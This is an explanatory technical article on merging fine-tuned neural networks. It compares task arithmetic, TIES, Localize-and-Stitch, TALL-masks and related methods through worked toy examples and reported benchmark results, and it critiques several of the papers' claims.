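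Neural networks aren't linear, so updates that work separately may not work when added together. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers an explanation for why they can. At each layer, the merged model's features are approximately the sum of the features from models that each have only one of the updates.

When that approximation fails, or when two tasks need opposite changes to the same weight, the changes made for one task reduce accuracy on the other. This loss is called task interference. When He and colleagues merged their twelve RoBERTa-base models by task arithmetic with the best scaling factor, average accuracy fell from 81.1% to 67.5%, and accuracy on TREC fell from 93.8% to 32.0%.

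### Trimming the updates and voting on a sign

TIES-Merging, which Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, was the first widely used method to merge only selected parts of each update. It has three steps:

1. **Trim.** Keep the largest entries of each update, usually the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the positive entries and the negative entries separately, and pick the sign with the larger total.
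3. **Merge.** Average the entries that have the elected sign and ignore the others.

The method then multiplies the result by a scaling factor and adds it to the pretrained model. The vote should stop opposing changes from cancelling out, but a task that loses the vote gets a change in the wrong direction.

### Localize-and-Stitch

He and colleagues' method, which appeared in 2024 and in the journal TMLR in 2025, replaces the trimming with a learned mask for each task, using the L1 penalty on mask entries and keeping about 1% of the parameters. It then averages the updates wherever regions coincide:

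$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_i' \odot \tau_i, \qquad \gamma'_{i,k} = \frac{\gamma_{i,k}}{\sum_{j}\gamma_{j,k}}$$

A weight that lies in only one task's region gets that task's full update. If three regions contain it, it gets the average of the three updates, and if none does, it keeps its pretrained value. This merging method has no scaling factor to tune.

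Suppose a toy classifier has one weight for each of five words, all starting at zero. One copy is trained on film reviews and another on flashlight reviews. "Long" is a complaint about a film but praise for a flashlight's battery. The flashlight model learned a negative weight for "funny", perhaps from a few reviews that mention a funny smell, but its mask excludes that weight because few flashlight reviews use the word. The film region is "funny" and "long", and the flashlight region is "long" and "sturdy". In this example, TIES keeps the three largest changes from each update, since 20% of five weights would be only one.

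| | funny | long | sturdy | very | it | "Long but funny" (film, positive) | "Long battery life" (flashlight, positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film update | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | |
| Flashlight update | −0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | | 0.4 |
| Plain average | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| TIES | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

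The plain average gets the film review wrong because the flashlight model's incidental change to "funny" nearly cancels the film model's. A different scaling factor wouldn't help, since it would multiply every score by the same positive number. Both selective methods fix this error. TIES discards the flashlight model's change because its sign is outvoted, and Localize-and-Stitch never includes that change.

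None of the methods gets "Long battery life" right, because the two tasks need opposite signs for "long" and a single weight can't have both. Localize-and-Stitch produces a weight near zero, while TIES keeps the film model's full value.

Tasks can interfere even when their regions are separate. "Sturdy but long" is a negative film review, and the film model scores it at −0.5. The merged model from Localize-and-Stitch scores it at +1.0, because the flashlight update to "sturdy" now applies to films, even though "sturdy" isn't in the film region. Keeping regions apart prevents two tasks from changing the same weight, but each task still runs on a network that contains the other tasks' changes.

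### Results on twelve language tasks and eight image tasks

He and colleagues merged their twelve RoBERTa models and, separately, eight versions of the image model CLIP ViT-B/32. The image tasks include recognizing traffic signs, satellite images and makes of car.

| Average accuracy (%) | Uses task data | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | – | 81.1 | 90.5 |
| Plain average | no | 56.3 | 65.8 |
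| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | no | 62.6 | 69.2 |
| TIES | no | 60.0 | 72.5 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, 5% most-moved | no | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| Task arithmetic, tuned λ | yes | 67.5 | 70.1 |
| TIES, tuned λ | yes | 62.1 | 73.6 |
| Fisher merging | yes | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| RegMean | yes | 73.9 | 71.8 |
| AdaMerging | yes | 63.7 | 80.1 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, learned 1% | yes | 75.9 | 79.9 |

Fisher merging averages the models, weighting each parameter by its Fisher information. RegMean chooses each layer's weights so that the layer's outputs stay close to those of the separate models on sample inputs. AdaMerging learns a scaling factor for every layer of every model by making the merged model more confident on the unlabeled test set. Consensus Merging keeps only weights that matter to at least two tasks. It reached at most 71.5% on language and 74.8% on images.

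On language, the learned masks lead RegMean by 2 points, but nearly three quarters of that lead comes from QNLI, where the masks scored 73.4% and RegMean 55.9%. The two are nearly tied on the four sentiment datasets. On images, AdaMerging is very slightly ahead of the masks. He et al. report that AdaMerging takes about 15 times as long as their method. It took nearly 23 hours to merge the language models, compared with 85 minutes for learning and merging the masks.

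The merged models still perform well below the separate ones. The single-task grafts from He and colleagues lost a point or less on average, but combining the regions in one model loses another 4.5 points on language and 9.6 on images, so most of the remaining loss comes from interference. In language, scores on the sentiment tasks barely change, but SNLI drops from 79.1% to 62.1% and TREC from 93.8% to 78.2%.

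### The version without data

When there are no labeled examples, Localize-and-Stitch keeps the 5% of parameters that moved most in each update and averages them in the same way. This version beat tuned task arithmetic by 6 points on language and 4 on images without any tuning. Its advantage must come from how it selects and combines the fine-tuned changes, because without labels it can't run a mask search that might create part of the skill.

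The learned masks had a better average on language, but the version without data scored higher on eight of the twelve tasks, including SNLI, MNLI, RTE and QQP. The learned masks scored higher on only four, though by 32 points on TREC and 18 on QNLI. Keeping the parameters that moved most seems to work well enough for many tasks and very badly for a few.

TIES also starts by keeping the most-moved parameters, so the two can be compared at the same kept share:

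| Average accuracy (%) | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Localize-and-Stitch without data, 5% | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| TIES, 5% | 51.0 | 67.1 |
| TIES, 20% | 60.0 | 72.5 |

At 5%, both methods select the same entries. If both add the merged update at full strength, as the appendix's settings for TIES suggest, they can differ only where regions overlap and the signs conflict. Averaging shrinks the change there, while TIES applies the change with the winning sign in full. The 22-point gap on language suggests that when two tasks change a weight in opposite directions, leaving it near its pretrained value is much safer than applying only one task's change.

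He et al. attribute TIES's poor performance to the small number of tasks voting on each weight. Even when TIES keeps 20% of each update, most overlaps involve only two or three of the twelve tasks, and a vote between two tasks favors whichever moved the weight further. To test this explanation, they merged only the QNLI and MNLI models, and TIES did worse than a plain average at every share of the updates they tried keeping.

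Smaller regions also overlap less. If twelve tasks each had a region covering 1% of the weights, placed at random, about 90% of the weights in each region would belong to that task alone. That share would fall to 57% with 5% regions and 9% with 20% regions. Real regions aren't placed at random, but the calculation shows why a mask that captures a task in 1% of the parameters has an advantage over one that needs 20%. Shrinking the regions stops helping once they no longer contain the skill.

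### Related tasks, new tasks and old abilities

Selection matters most when the tasks differ. He and colleagues merged four sentiment models and, separately, four models for unlike tasks (SST-2, TREC, Subj and MNLI). The first row averages the scores of the separate models:

| Average accuracy (%) | Four sentiment tasks | Four unlike tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 87.8 | 80.2 |
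| TIES | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 88.0 | 83.1 |

On the sentiment tasks, every merged model slightly beats the separate ones, so there was no interference to remove. On the dissimilar tasks, Localize-and-Stitch loses 3.7 points and task arithmetic loses 6.6. This advantage is modest with only four tasks but grows to more than 8 points with all twelve.

The method is also convenient when tasks arrive one at a time. Each mask depends only on its own model, so adding a task means learning one new mask and updating the averages, whereas methods with a tuned scaling factor have to repeat the search. He and colleagues started with SST-2 and CR and added four more tasks. Localize-and-Stitch consistently outperformed four other merging methods and a single model trained on the tasks in sequence, and the gap grew as they added tasks. Storing a region takes about 7 MB for RoBERTa-base,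 compared with 650 MB for the full model.

Merging can also damage abilities that the pretrained model had before fine-tuning. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without task-specific training, so He and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy after merging the eight image models. Localize-and-Stitch changed only about 7% of the parameters in total and kept more of the original accuracy than the other methods they compared. They attribute this to the small number of changed parameters. Some of the benefit could instead come from a smaller overall change, since task arithmetic with a low scaling factor would also stay close to the pretrained model.

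### A weak test on GPT2-XL

RoBERTa-base and CLIP ViT-B/32 are small, so He and colleagues also merged the three larger GPT2-XL models from their grafting tests:

| Score (%) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 27.3 | 48.8 | 47.2 | 41.1 |
| Plain average | 23.4 | 39.0 | 40.6 | 34.4 |
| TIES | 23.3 | 44.8 | 31.0 | 33.0 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, 5% most-moved | 25.6 | 39.4 | 42.7 | 35.9 |
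| Localize-and-Stitch, learned 1% | 24.7 | 38.8 | 46.7 | 36.7 |

The individual scores don't support the claim by He and colleagues that the averages prove the method works for complex generative tasks. On MMLU, the separate model barely beats the 25% expected from guessing, and the merge with learned masks falls slightly below that. On TruthfulQA, the learned masks did no better than a plain average and 6 points worse than TIES. Nearly all of the lead over plain averaging comes from one task, ARC. Good test models were apparently hard to find, since He and colleagues tried dozens of fine-tuned GPT2-XL versions and most didn't clearly beat the original on their own task.

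### Does selection still help in larger models?

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) gives reason to doubt this. It reports that all the merging methods tested performed about equally well on instruction-tuned PaLM-2 models with 64 billion parameters, however many models were merged. It concludes that plain averaging can be sufficient for large, capable models. Its lead author also led the work on TIES, and so had no obvious interest in that result. But some of the tasks, such as sentiment analysis and spotting paraphrases, were fairly easy, and interference may be hard to see on them.

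Selection looks better in *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which uses harder tasks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters for following instructions, mathematics, other languages, coding or safety, then merged the five specialists with each of eight methods. Both versions of Localize-and-Stitch consistently scored high. TIES, which also selects, ranked above plain averaging overall but below task arithmetic, which does not select, so the results support Localize-and-Stitch more than selection in general. DARE, which selects at random, did worse than plain averaging.

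This comparison isn't independent, since four of the six authors also developed Localize-and-Stitch. It also doesn't show that a tiny region is enough for models of this size. The version without data needed more than 10% of the parameters, and He and colleagues searched from 10% up to 50%. They suggest that larger models spread knowledge more widely, but the optimizer could also explain the difference. They trained the earlier RoBERTa models with SGD but the *MergeBench* models with AdamW, under which how far a parameter moves is a poorer guide to its importance. Fine-tuning one of the larger models with SGD and repeating the search would separate the two explanations.

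Merging worked better in stronger models. The best methods recovered about 80% of the specialists' performance in pretrained models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, and over 90% in pretrained models with 8 and 9 billion and in instruction-tuned models. He et al. think specialists stay closer together when they share more training. But instruction-tuned models can already do much of the specialists' work before they specialize, so their recovery figures probably overstate how much merging preserved.

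They recommend trying a plain average first because it takes almost no compute, then task arithmetic or the data-free version of Localize-and-Stitch. TIES and DARE took the longest because each needs a search over 30 combinations of the share of the update to keep and the scaling factor. Learned masks need no search, but training them takes about as much memory as full fine-tuning.

An independent comparison came out less well for selection. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. These versions had mixed and sometimes overlapping purposes, including finance, Italian and removing refusals. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the starting model over 16 benchmarks:

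| Change in accuracy (points) | 2 models merged | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Task arithmetic" | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |

On average, a single fine-tuned version scored 1.1 points lower than its starting model. The method that Hitit and colleagues call task arithmetic is a plain average of the updates, since it divides their sum by the number of models and uses a scaling factor of 1. It clearly beats TIES when four or more models are merged. Three methods that alter the main directions of the updates also failed to improve on it reliably, and two of them made the models steadily worse.

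The updates point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when averaged, which helps to explain why averaging is safe. The average of twelve unrelated updates of equal length has only $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 29%, of the length of each. TIES removes much of this cancellation by discarding small entries and opposing signs. Hitit and colleagues suggest that the resulting update is large but doesn't encode any shared skill. This fits their tuning results, in which TIES worked best at a scaling factor of 0.1, the lowest they tried, and got worse as the factor rose.

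They also claim that averaging often beats the best single fine-tuned version. That comparison can't be right as published, because in the same table 17–75% of the single versions beat the "best" one. The comparison with the starting models doesn't have this problem.

Hitit and colleagues tested whether merging many miscellaneous models improves general ability, which is a different goal from preserving five distinct specialties. They didn't test Localize-and-Stitch, so their result is evidence against TIES but not against learned masks.

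A smaller experiment of theirs comes closer to the usual purpose of merging. They merged three mathematics and three medical versions of Qwen3, and the combined model did almost as well in each field as a merge of that field's three models alone. They conclude that distinct fields hardly interfere, which would leave a selective method little to fix. But they compared merges only with other merges, and averaging the three models within a field may already have weakened their specialist skills. Scores for the separate specialists and the original Qwen3 would show whether the single-field merges had any specialist skill left to lose.

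## Recovering single tasks from an already merged model

The merged models described so far lost accuracy on most of their tasks. Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that the skills survive merging and that accuracy drops because the other tasks' changes interfere with them. Their method, TALL-masks, switches off a different part of the merged update for each task, and it often recovers nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy. However, someone has to specify which task each input belongs to.

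### Comparing a task's change with everyone else's

Write $\tau_t$ for the weight update of task $t$ and $\tau_{\text{sum}}$ for the sum of all the updates. The goal is a mask $\gamma_t$ that makes the masked sum as close as possible to the task's own update. Wang and colleagues measure closeness by the L1 distance:

$$\|\gamma_t \odot \tau_{\text{sum}} - \tau_t\|_1 = \sum_k \big|\gamma_{t,k}\,\tau_{\text{sum},k} - \tau_{t,k}\big|$$

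Each mask entry affects only its own term, so we can choose the entries one at a time. If the entry is 0, the parameter keeps its pretrained value and misses its fine-tuned value by $|\tau_{t,k}|$. If the entry is 1, the parameter gets the whole summed change and misses by $|\tau_{\text{sum},k} - \tau_{t,k}|$, which is the combined change of the other tasks. The entry should therefore be 1 when the task's own change is at least as large as that combined change. (Squared distance would give the same rule, since the smaller of two errors also has the smaller square.)

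In practice, Wang and colleagues add a threshold factor $\lambda_t$:

$$\gamma_{t,k} = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad |\tau_{t,k}| \ge \lambda_t\,\big|\tau_{\text{sum},k} - \tau_{t,k}\big|$$

A smaller factor includes more entries in the mask. For each task, they try factors from 0.2 to 0.6 and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out examples. A factor of 1 minimizes the distance, but it is outside this range, so the derivation motivates the rule without fully justifying the masks they use.

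Three tasks and four parameters are enough to show what the factor does:

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update of task A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Update of task B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Update of task C | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Combined change of B and C | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Rebuilt update for A, factor 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
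| Tasks that keep the entry, factor 1 | A | A, B | none | A |
| Tasks that keep the entry, factor 0.4 | A | A, B | A, B, C | A, B |

With a factor of 1, the rebuilt update for A is 1.2 from the original, compared with 1.5 for the unmasked sum and 2.3 for no change. But task C keeps nothing, and no task keeps $w_3$, even though all three changed it identically, because the sum of their changes is too large compared with any one of them. Lowering the factor to 0.4 restores $w_3$ for all three tasks, but also gives B a change of +0.2 in $w_4$ instead of the −0.4 it needs.

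The rebuilt model contains summed values at positions where the task's own change is large enough compared with the rest, whereas a graft contains the task's fine-tuned values.

### Near-complete recovery, at one bit per weight

Wang and colleagues tested the masks on CLIP image models with up to 20 tasks, and on T5-large, a text model with about 780 million parameters. The last column shows a baseline that stores each task's most-moved entries separately in about the same total space:

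| Recovery (%) | Task arithmetic | TALL-masks | Most-moved entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | 76.5 | 99.7 | 98.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 20 tasks | 66.8 | 99.2 | 91.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 20 tasks | 78.0 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| T5-large, 7 tasks | 85.3 | 102.2 | 93.5 |
| T5-large, 11 tasks | 81.8 | 96.2 | 81.4 |

Recovery was about 99% or higher in all the image experiments but only some of the language ones. With the merged update computed by TIES instead of a plain sum, recovery was 99.7% on 20 image tasks with ViT-B/32 but 95.4% on the seven language tasks.

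The method saves a lot of storage because each extra task adds only a mask with one bit per parameter. For the 20 image models, Wang and colleagues report a reduction from 57 to 8.2 "Gb". Their formula gives storage in bits, so these are gigabits, or about 7.1 and 1.0 gigabytes.

Learned grafts would save even more storage. RoBERTa-base and twelve of the 1% regions from He and colleagues take about 730 MB. TALL-masks would need about 1,540 MB for the same twelve tasks, because it stores the summed update as well as a mask of about 20 MB per task. The most-moved entries in the table are a weaker alternative than these learned regions, which recover about 99% of the fine-tuned accuracy.

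### The masks cover a quarter to half of the network

TALL-masks keep far more parameters than grafting regions do. He and colleagues ran the rule on their own models and measured the average kept share:

| Threshold factor | Language models | Image models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| 0.3 | 43.2% | 41.4% |
| 0.4 | 38.6% | 34.6% |

Every factor that Wang and colleagues used gave at least 25%. That is at least 25 times the size of a 1% region and at least 2,500 times the size of Panigrahi and colleagues' 0.01% regions.

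The share of entries kept is weak evidence of how many parameters a skill needs, because the rule doesn't use the loss and would keep many entries even if there were no skill to find. If eight updates were independent random numbers from the same normal distribution, each task's mask would keep about 69% of the entries at a factor of 0.2 and about 48% at 0.4.

### Interference without overlap

Wang and colleagues claim that merging hides skills without erasing them. Their cleanest evidence is a controlled experiment in which they trained a CLIP model separately on each of eight image tasks, changing a different random eighth of the weights each time. No two updates change the same weight, so adding them can't cancel or overwrite anything. Keeping only a task's own eighth of the summed updates restores that task's model exactly.

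Yet the merged model kept only 76.6% of the separate models' accuracy. Updates from ordinary fine-tuning, which overlap almost everywhere, kept 77.0%. Wang and colleagues tried scaling factors up to 1, the value that adds every change at full strength, but this evidently didn't solve the problem.

The loss must come from how the changes act together, since each task's layers now receive features that the other tasks' changes have altered. Making the regions small seems to help more than keeping them from overlapping. On the same eight tasks, merging He and colleagues' 1% regions reduced accuracy by about 11% relative to the separate grafts, half the reduction from merging the disjoint eighths, although the two experiments trained their models differently.

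The evidence from ordinary fine-tuning is weaker. In the controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues fixed the masks before training, so the masks contain no information about the tasks and everything task-specific must be in the sum. The TALL-masks rule, however, computes each mask from the fine-tuned model that the mask is supposed to recover. A mask that keeps a third to a half of the weights can store almost one bit of information per weight. Liu and colleagues' one-bit compression showed that this much information can preserve most of what fine-tuning added, even without a merged update.

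So part of the recovered skill may come from the mask. The results with many tasks fit this. A single task makes up a much smaller part of a 20-task sum than of an 8-task sum, but recovery with ViT-B/32 barely fell, from 99.7% to 99.2%. One test would be to leave a task out of the sum and build its mask over the other tasks' changes. If accuracy still recovered, the information would not have come from the merged update. The mask's role is more obvious in *EMR-Merging* (2024), a similar method that builds one shared update, keeps the entries whose sign matches the task's own change, and rescales the result to the right total size. Its mask is essentially a record of the signs of the task's update.

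### Weights useful to no task, to one or to several

The masks can also improve a single merged model when the task of each input is unknown. Wang and colleagues count how many tasks' masks include each weight, taking inclusion as a sign that the weight is useful to that task. They call weights in no mask "catastrophic", weights in exactly one mask "selfish", and weights in two or more "general". Consensus Merging applies the summed update only to the general weights and leaves all others at their pretrained values.

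"Useful to no task" is a loose description of the catastrophic weights, because some of them may be weights that many tasks change in the same direction. A weight falls into this class when, for every task, the other tasks' combined change outweighs the task's own, as with $w_3$ in the toy example at a factor of 1. With the unscaled sum in Wang and colleagues' formula, a weight that eight tasks changed equally would enter a mask only at a factor of 1/7 or less, and the lowest factor they try is 0.2.

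Removing them helps all the same. The table separates the effect of removing the weights in no mask from the effect of also removing those in one. (IA)³ is a form of fine-tuning that trains only small vectors that rescale activations:

| Average accuracy (%) | Merged update | Without weights in no mask | Also without weights in one mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic, ViT-B/32, 20 tasks | 60.6 | 64.5 | 65.4 |
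| Task arithmetic, ViT-L/14, 20 tasks | 74.0 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| TIES, ViT-B/32, 20 tasks | 63.3 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| TIES, ViT-L/14, 20 tasks | 75.7 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| Task arithmetic, T5-large with (IA)³, 7 tasks | 67.1 | 70.9 | 66.6 |
| TIES, T5-large with (IA)³, 7 tasks | 66.0 | 71.3 | 67.6 |

With task arithmetic on images, at least three quarters of the improvement comes from removing the weights that are in no task's mask. Also removing the weights that are in only one task's mask adds about a point of accuracy in that case, but lowers accuracy in the other four rows.

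### Should a merged model keep weights that serve one task?

Localize-and-Stitch does almost the opposite of Consensus Merging and scored higher in He and colleagues' comparison. Its regions for eight image tasks each cover 1% of the parameters and together change about 7%. At least six sevenths of the changed parameters therefore belong to only one task, and Consensus Merging's rule would delete all of these single-task parameters.

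The two methods are more similar than they seem. Both return the weights outside every mask to their pretrained values, and this step accounts for most of the improvement in Wang and colleagues' results. The methods treat weights in exactly one mask differently, but their masks also select different kinds of weights. A TALL-mask selects weights that the task moved a fair distance compared with the other tasks, many of which probably don't matter to the task, while a learned 1% mask selects weights that lower the task's loss when copied.

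A single-task weight is worth keeping if it helps its own task more than it harms the others, which is much more likely after a strict selection than after a loose one. The TIES rows fit this explanation, because TIES has already discarded roughly the 80% of weights that changed least in each update. The single-task weights that remain are therefore more likely to be important, and removing them hurts performance. Researchers could test this directly by removing the single-task weights for masks of several sizes and measuring how much the task that uses them gets worse and how much the others improve.

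Later methods differ on whether to favor parameters that work across tasks or parameters specific to one task. *CALM* (2025) adds tasks one at a time and looks for a small set of parameters for each, but evaluates them by how well they work for all the tasks together. *CASS* (2026) aims to preserve task-specific parts, and selects whole attention heads and feed-forward neurons by running example inputs through a model. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) merges repeatedly and combines task-specific masks with a consensus mask.

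### Guessing the task at run time

TALL-masks works only if the correct mask for each input is known. That requirement is easy to meet when every input comes from a labeled benchmark, but not when one model receives a mixed stream of requests.

Son, Jung and Baik (2026), in *Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging*, guess the task from the input. They run 32 examples of each task through the pretrained model, average the resulting feature vectors to get a center $\mu_t$, and use SVD to find the main directions $V_t$ in which the examples vary around it. For a new input with features $z$, they calculate the part of its offset from the center that those directions don't explain:

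$$R_t(z) = \big\|(I - V_t V_t^\top)(z - \mu_t)\big\|_2$$

The input goes to the task with the smallest value. On eight image tasks, this picked the right task 99.0% of the time, against 95.8% for choosing the nearest center.

With ViT-B/32 and TALL-masks over the plain sum, guessing the task gave 92.3% accuracy on 8 tasks and 89.6% on 20, compared with the 92.6% and 90.6% that Wang and colleagues got with the task known. The TIES version did far worse on 20 tasks, with 82.2% instead of 91.1%. The masks probably came out worse when Son and colleagues rebuilt them. Wrong guesses can't explain the difference, because the guess depends only on the pretrained model and is the same for both versions.

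Run-time selection made each input take about five times as long (0.004 seconds instead of 0.0008) and raised memory use from 1.3 to 1.8 GB. The larger problem is that the system picks a mask even when an input belongs to none of the known tasks. On six image datasets outside the original eight, it scored 62.6%. That is higher than most other merging methods, which Son and colleagues present as robustness, but lower than the roughly 69% that Wang and colleagues' averages imply for the unmodified CLIP model on those datasets. Applying no mask would have been better, so a practical system would also need a way to recognize unfamiliar inputs.

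Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model*, use the same kind of guess but store no masks. They train a small module to predict the difference between the merged model and each specialist, as a low-rank matrix for every layer, and report recovering over 95% of the specialists' performance. The system needs the specialists' weights only during training. Because the module's only input is the identity of the task, it has to hold a compressed copy of each difference in its own weights, so its success isn't evidence that the merged model had kept the skills.

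### Skills stored as separate packs

If every task needs its own stored data, the merged update may not be worth keeping. In *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models Via Modular SkillPacks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) leave it out and store a compressed update, or SkillPack, for each skill alongside an unchanged language model. They fine-tune all the parameters, often on answers from stronger models. Then they keep only the largest changes in the embedding and output layers, replace the attention and feed-forward updates with low-rank matrices, and store the numbers at reduced precision. A small trained classifier picks the pack for each input, or a person assigns packs to known types of task.

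In one test, six chat models were merged into one with 7 billion parameters. Adding the packs brought the total to 9.2 billion, compared with 16.7 billion for TALL-masks, and gave a slightly higher score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10 (7.70 against 7.53). In another test, packs for biomedicine, finance and law averaged 49.6%, compared with 49.7% for three separate specialist models and 45.7% for the original model. These packs were each 10% of the model's size and kept about 97% of the specialists' gain. Packs of 5% lost accuracy, especially on harder tasks and after DPO.

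Du and colleagues also tried Panigrahi and colleagues' grafting on Llama 3.1 8B, with a budget of 10% of the parameters. After training on coding and then mathematics, the grafted model averaged 61.3 on seven tests, compared with 64.3 for the packs and 59.0 for the original model. Grafting helped, but it kept a share of the parameters a thousand times larger than in RoBERTa. The packs did better using low-rank matrices that change nearly every weight they apply to, so a pack's small size doesn't show that the skill is confined to a small region of the weights.

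The right pack is easy to identify for distinct fields like finance and biomedicine but ambiguous for similar skills. With the chat models, combining the outputs of the two most suitable packs raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, from 16.6% to 17.3%. It also doubled the computation for every answer, because the model has to run once for each pack.

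## How far regions for different tasks overlap and transfer

A system that picks a stored skill for each input has the most trouble when the skills are similar. Similar tasks may also rely on the same parameters. If so, the overlap between two regions could show how closely the tasks are related, and a region learned for one task might work for another. Both ideas have some support, but overlap figures are easy to misread without knowing how much two unrelated regions would overlap.

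### Measuring overlap and transfer

One-sided overlap is the share of one region that also lies in the other. Suppose region $A$ has 2,000 parameters, region $B$ has 8,000, and they share 1,000. The one-sided overlap is then 50% of $A$ and 12.5% of $B$. Jaccard overlap gives a single figure for the pair by dividing the shared parameters by all the parameters in either region, which here is 1,000/9,000, or about 11%.

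Two tasks can also change a shared parameter in opposite directions. The cosine similarity of the shared changes shows whether they agree:

$$\cos = \frac{\sum_{k \in A \cap B} \tau_{A,k}\,\tau_{B,k}}{\sqrt{\sum_{k \in A \cap B} \tau_{A,k}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k \in A \cap B} \tau_{B,k}^2}}$$

Here $\tau_{A,k}$ is the change that task $A$'s fine-tuning made to parameter $k$. The cosine is 1 if the two sets of changes are proportional and −1 if they are exactly opposed. If the regions share only one parameter, the cosine is always 1 or −1, so a high value means little when the overlap is tiny. He et al. give a similar warning.

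Transfer has to be tested separately, by grafting one task's region and measuring how much of the gain on another task it recovers. Regions with low overlap may still transfer, since many different subsets of an update can have the same effect.

### How much unrelated regions would overlap

If region $A$ has kept share $a$ and is chosen at random, it will contain about a fraction $a$ of any other region. For two random regions with kept shares $a$ and $b$, the expected Jaccard overlap is about

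$$\frac{ab}{a + b - ab}$$

When the regions are small and equal in size, this is roughly half the kept share:

| Kept share of each region | One-sided overlap by chance | Jaccard overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% |

He et al. compared the 1% regions of their twelve RoBERTa-base tasks and found a Jaccard overlap below 5% for most pairs, which they call minimal. But 5% is ten times the chance level. Two regions of 850,000 parameters with that overlap share about 81,000 of them, compared with 8,500 for random regions. Two tasks would therefore compete for few weights in a merged model, but the overlap is not small enough to show that they use unrelated parameters.

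Overlap above chance doesn't show that the tasks are related, because the mask search favors some parts of the network for every task. Two 1% regions chosen at random from the same tenth of the network would have a Jaccard overlap of 5.3%, compared with 0.5% if they were chosen from the whole network. A preference for LayerNorm has a smaller effect because LayerNorm has so few parameters. If each region contained a random half of RoBERTa's LayerNorm parameters, the chance level would be about 1%, and if each contained all of them, it would be 2.7%.

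A fairer chance level would keep the number of parameters that each region has in each weight matrix and shuffle only their positions. The expected number of shared parameters is then

$$\sum_m \frac{A_m B_m}{n_m}$$

where $A_m$ and $B_m$ are the numbers of parameters that the two regions have in matrix $m$, and $n_m$ is the size of the matrix. Only overlap beyond this number would suggest that two tasks need the same individual weights.

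A shared starting mask can also raise overlap. If two regions of 8,500 parameters have 850 starting parameters in common, these can produce an overlap of 5%, which is a thousand times the chance level. When the tasks have separate fine-tuned models, each search starts from the parameters that changed most in its own model, but these can coincide if some weights strongly affect the output on almost any task.

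### Sentiment tasks agree where they overlap

The four sentiment tasks that He and colleagues tested (SST-2, CR, MR and MPQA) stand out from the rest. Some pairs of them have a Jaccard overlap above 10%, which means that each region shares at least 18% of its parameters with the other. The cosine similarity of their weight changes is almost 1, so the separately fine-tuned models changed many of the same weights in nearly the same proportions.

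He and colleagues describe the cosine as a comparison of the masked updates but interpret it as agreement within the overlap. If they calculated it only over the shared entries, the other 80% or so of each region could still be specific to its dataset. If they calculated it over the whole masked updates, every unshared entry would count as zero in one of them and lower the cosine. A cosine near 1 would then mean that the shared entries contain nearly all of the change by squared size, which would be much stronger evidence of a common sentiment skill.

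The 10% overlap between SST-2 and CR is also hard to interpret without an upper reference point, such as the overlap between SST-2 regions from two separate fine-tuning runs. If those regions overlapped by only 12%, the 10% figure would mean that the two tasks use almost the same parameters. If they overlapped by 80%, most of each task's region would be specific to that task.

### One RoBERTa trained on eight tasks

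To study overlap within a single model, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with SGD on eight datasets at once, using 4,096 examples per class from each and drawing every batch from one randomly chosen dataset. The datasets covered sentiment, inference between sentences, paraphrase and topic classification. The model was about as accurate as the separate fine-tuned models, so training on the tasks together did not cause obvious interference.

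They then learned a region for each task, starting from an empty mask. The regions overlapped very little. Overlap was slightly higher between SST-2 and CR, which are both about reviews, and between SNLI and MNLI, which both ask whether one sentence follows from another.

Starting from an empty mask prevents the 850 starting parameters from inflating the overlap. But when all tasks use one model, their searches still tend to favor the same weights, the ones that fine-tuning moved most. This is because the gradient that trains each mask entry includes the distance its weight moved, which is the same for every task. Larger starting masks raised the overlap and made the differences in transfer between tasks less distinct.

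Grafting a single task's region mostly helped that task and a few similar ones. The regions for SST-2 and CR helped each other's tasks, as did those for SNLI and MNLI. QNLI's region also helped QQP, and Panigrahi and colleagues suggest this is because both datasets contain questions.

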